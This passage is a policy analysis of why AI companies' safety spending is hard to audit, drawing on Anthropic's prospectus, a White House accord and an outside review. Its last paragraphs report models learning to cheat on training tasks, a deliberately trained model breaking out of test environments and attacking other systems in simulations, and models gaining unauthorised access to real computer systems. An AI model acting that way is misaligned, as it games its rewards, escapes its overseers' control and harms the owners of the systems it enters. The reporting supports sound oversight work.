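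The White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the accord as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Neither account mentions safety spending. An external auditor could examine how a company labels its computing jobs, but would need a mandate.

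Stock-market filings may not show how much a company spends on AI safety, even though independent accountants have to audit the yearly accounts in them and investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, the company did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research, but acknowledged that this research competed with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

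Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year. Readers cannot tell from that total how much went to safety. Accounting rules do not define safety research, so a company that wanted to report it separately would have to write its own definition.

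The prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying AI's effects on economies and society, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Some of this might count as safety spending under the one-third proposal, which includes ethical use, but it would not under Anthropic's own list of alignment, interpretability and tests.

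Investors may also give companies a reason to understate safety costs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the filing. A developer could therefore define safety spending broadly in a public statement and narrowly in a prospectus. Readers could catch this by comparing the two, but only if both contained a figure.

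Embedded evaluators come closest to checking safety spending. Anthropic plans to let people from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It expects them to monitor measurements like those it published in September, which include how it divides its compute. If the evaluators can see the job records, they could test the 6 per cent figure and ask for data from other weeks. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the evaluators can publish their own figure when it differs from the company's.

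An outside review of an AI company may not cover its spending. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, assessed one section of an Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence, and it recommended a larger sample for the company's surveys of how staff use its models. The review tested Anthropic's reasoning about a risk, which may matter more than its budget, but it did not check what the company spent.

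### Whether the work made systems safer

Even a perfect audit of safety spending would measure effort and could not show what the spending achieved. The Superalignment team received little compute but still published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. With more funding, the team might have achieved more, or it might have spent the money on an approach that failed. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic described the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

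Some useful safety work would hardly appear in a spending figure. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after staff saw signs that it was learning to cheat. In April the company froze changes to its training environments, the tasks on which it rewards models, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. An accountant could record the discarded training as capability compute and the freeze as a delay, although both were meant to make the models safer.

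To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is better evidence that repairing environments helps than any count of the hours spent on it, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself. The repairs did not prevent every failure. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it suspected that environments it had failed to fix had contributed.
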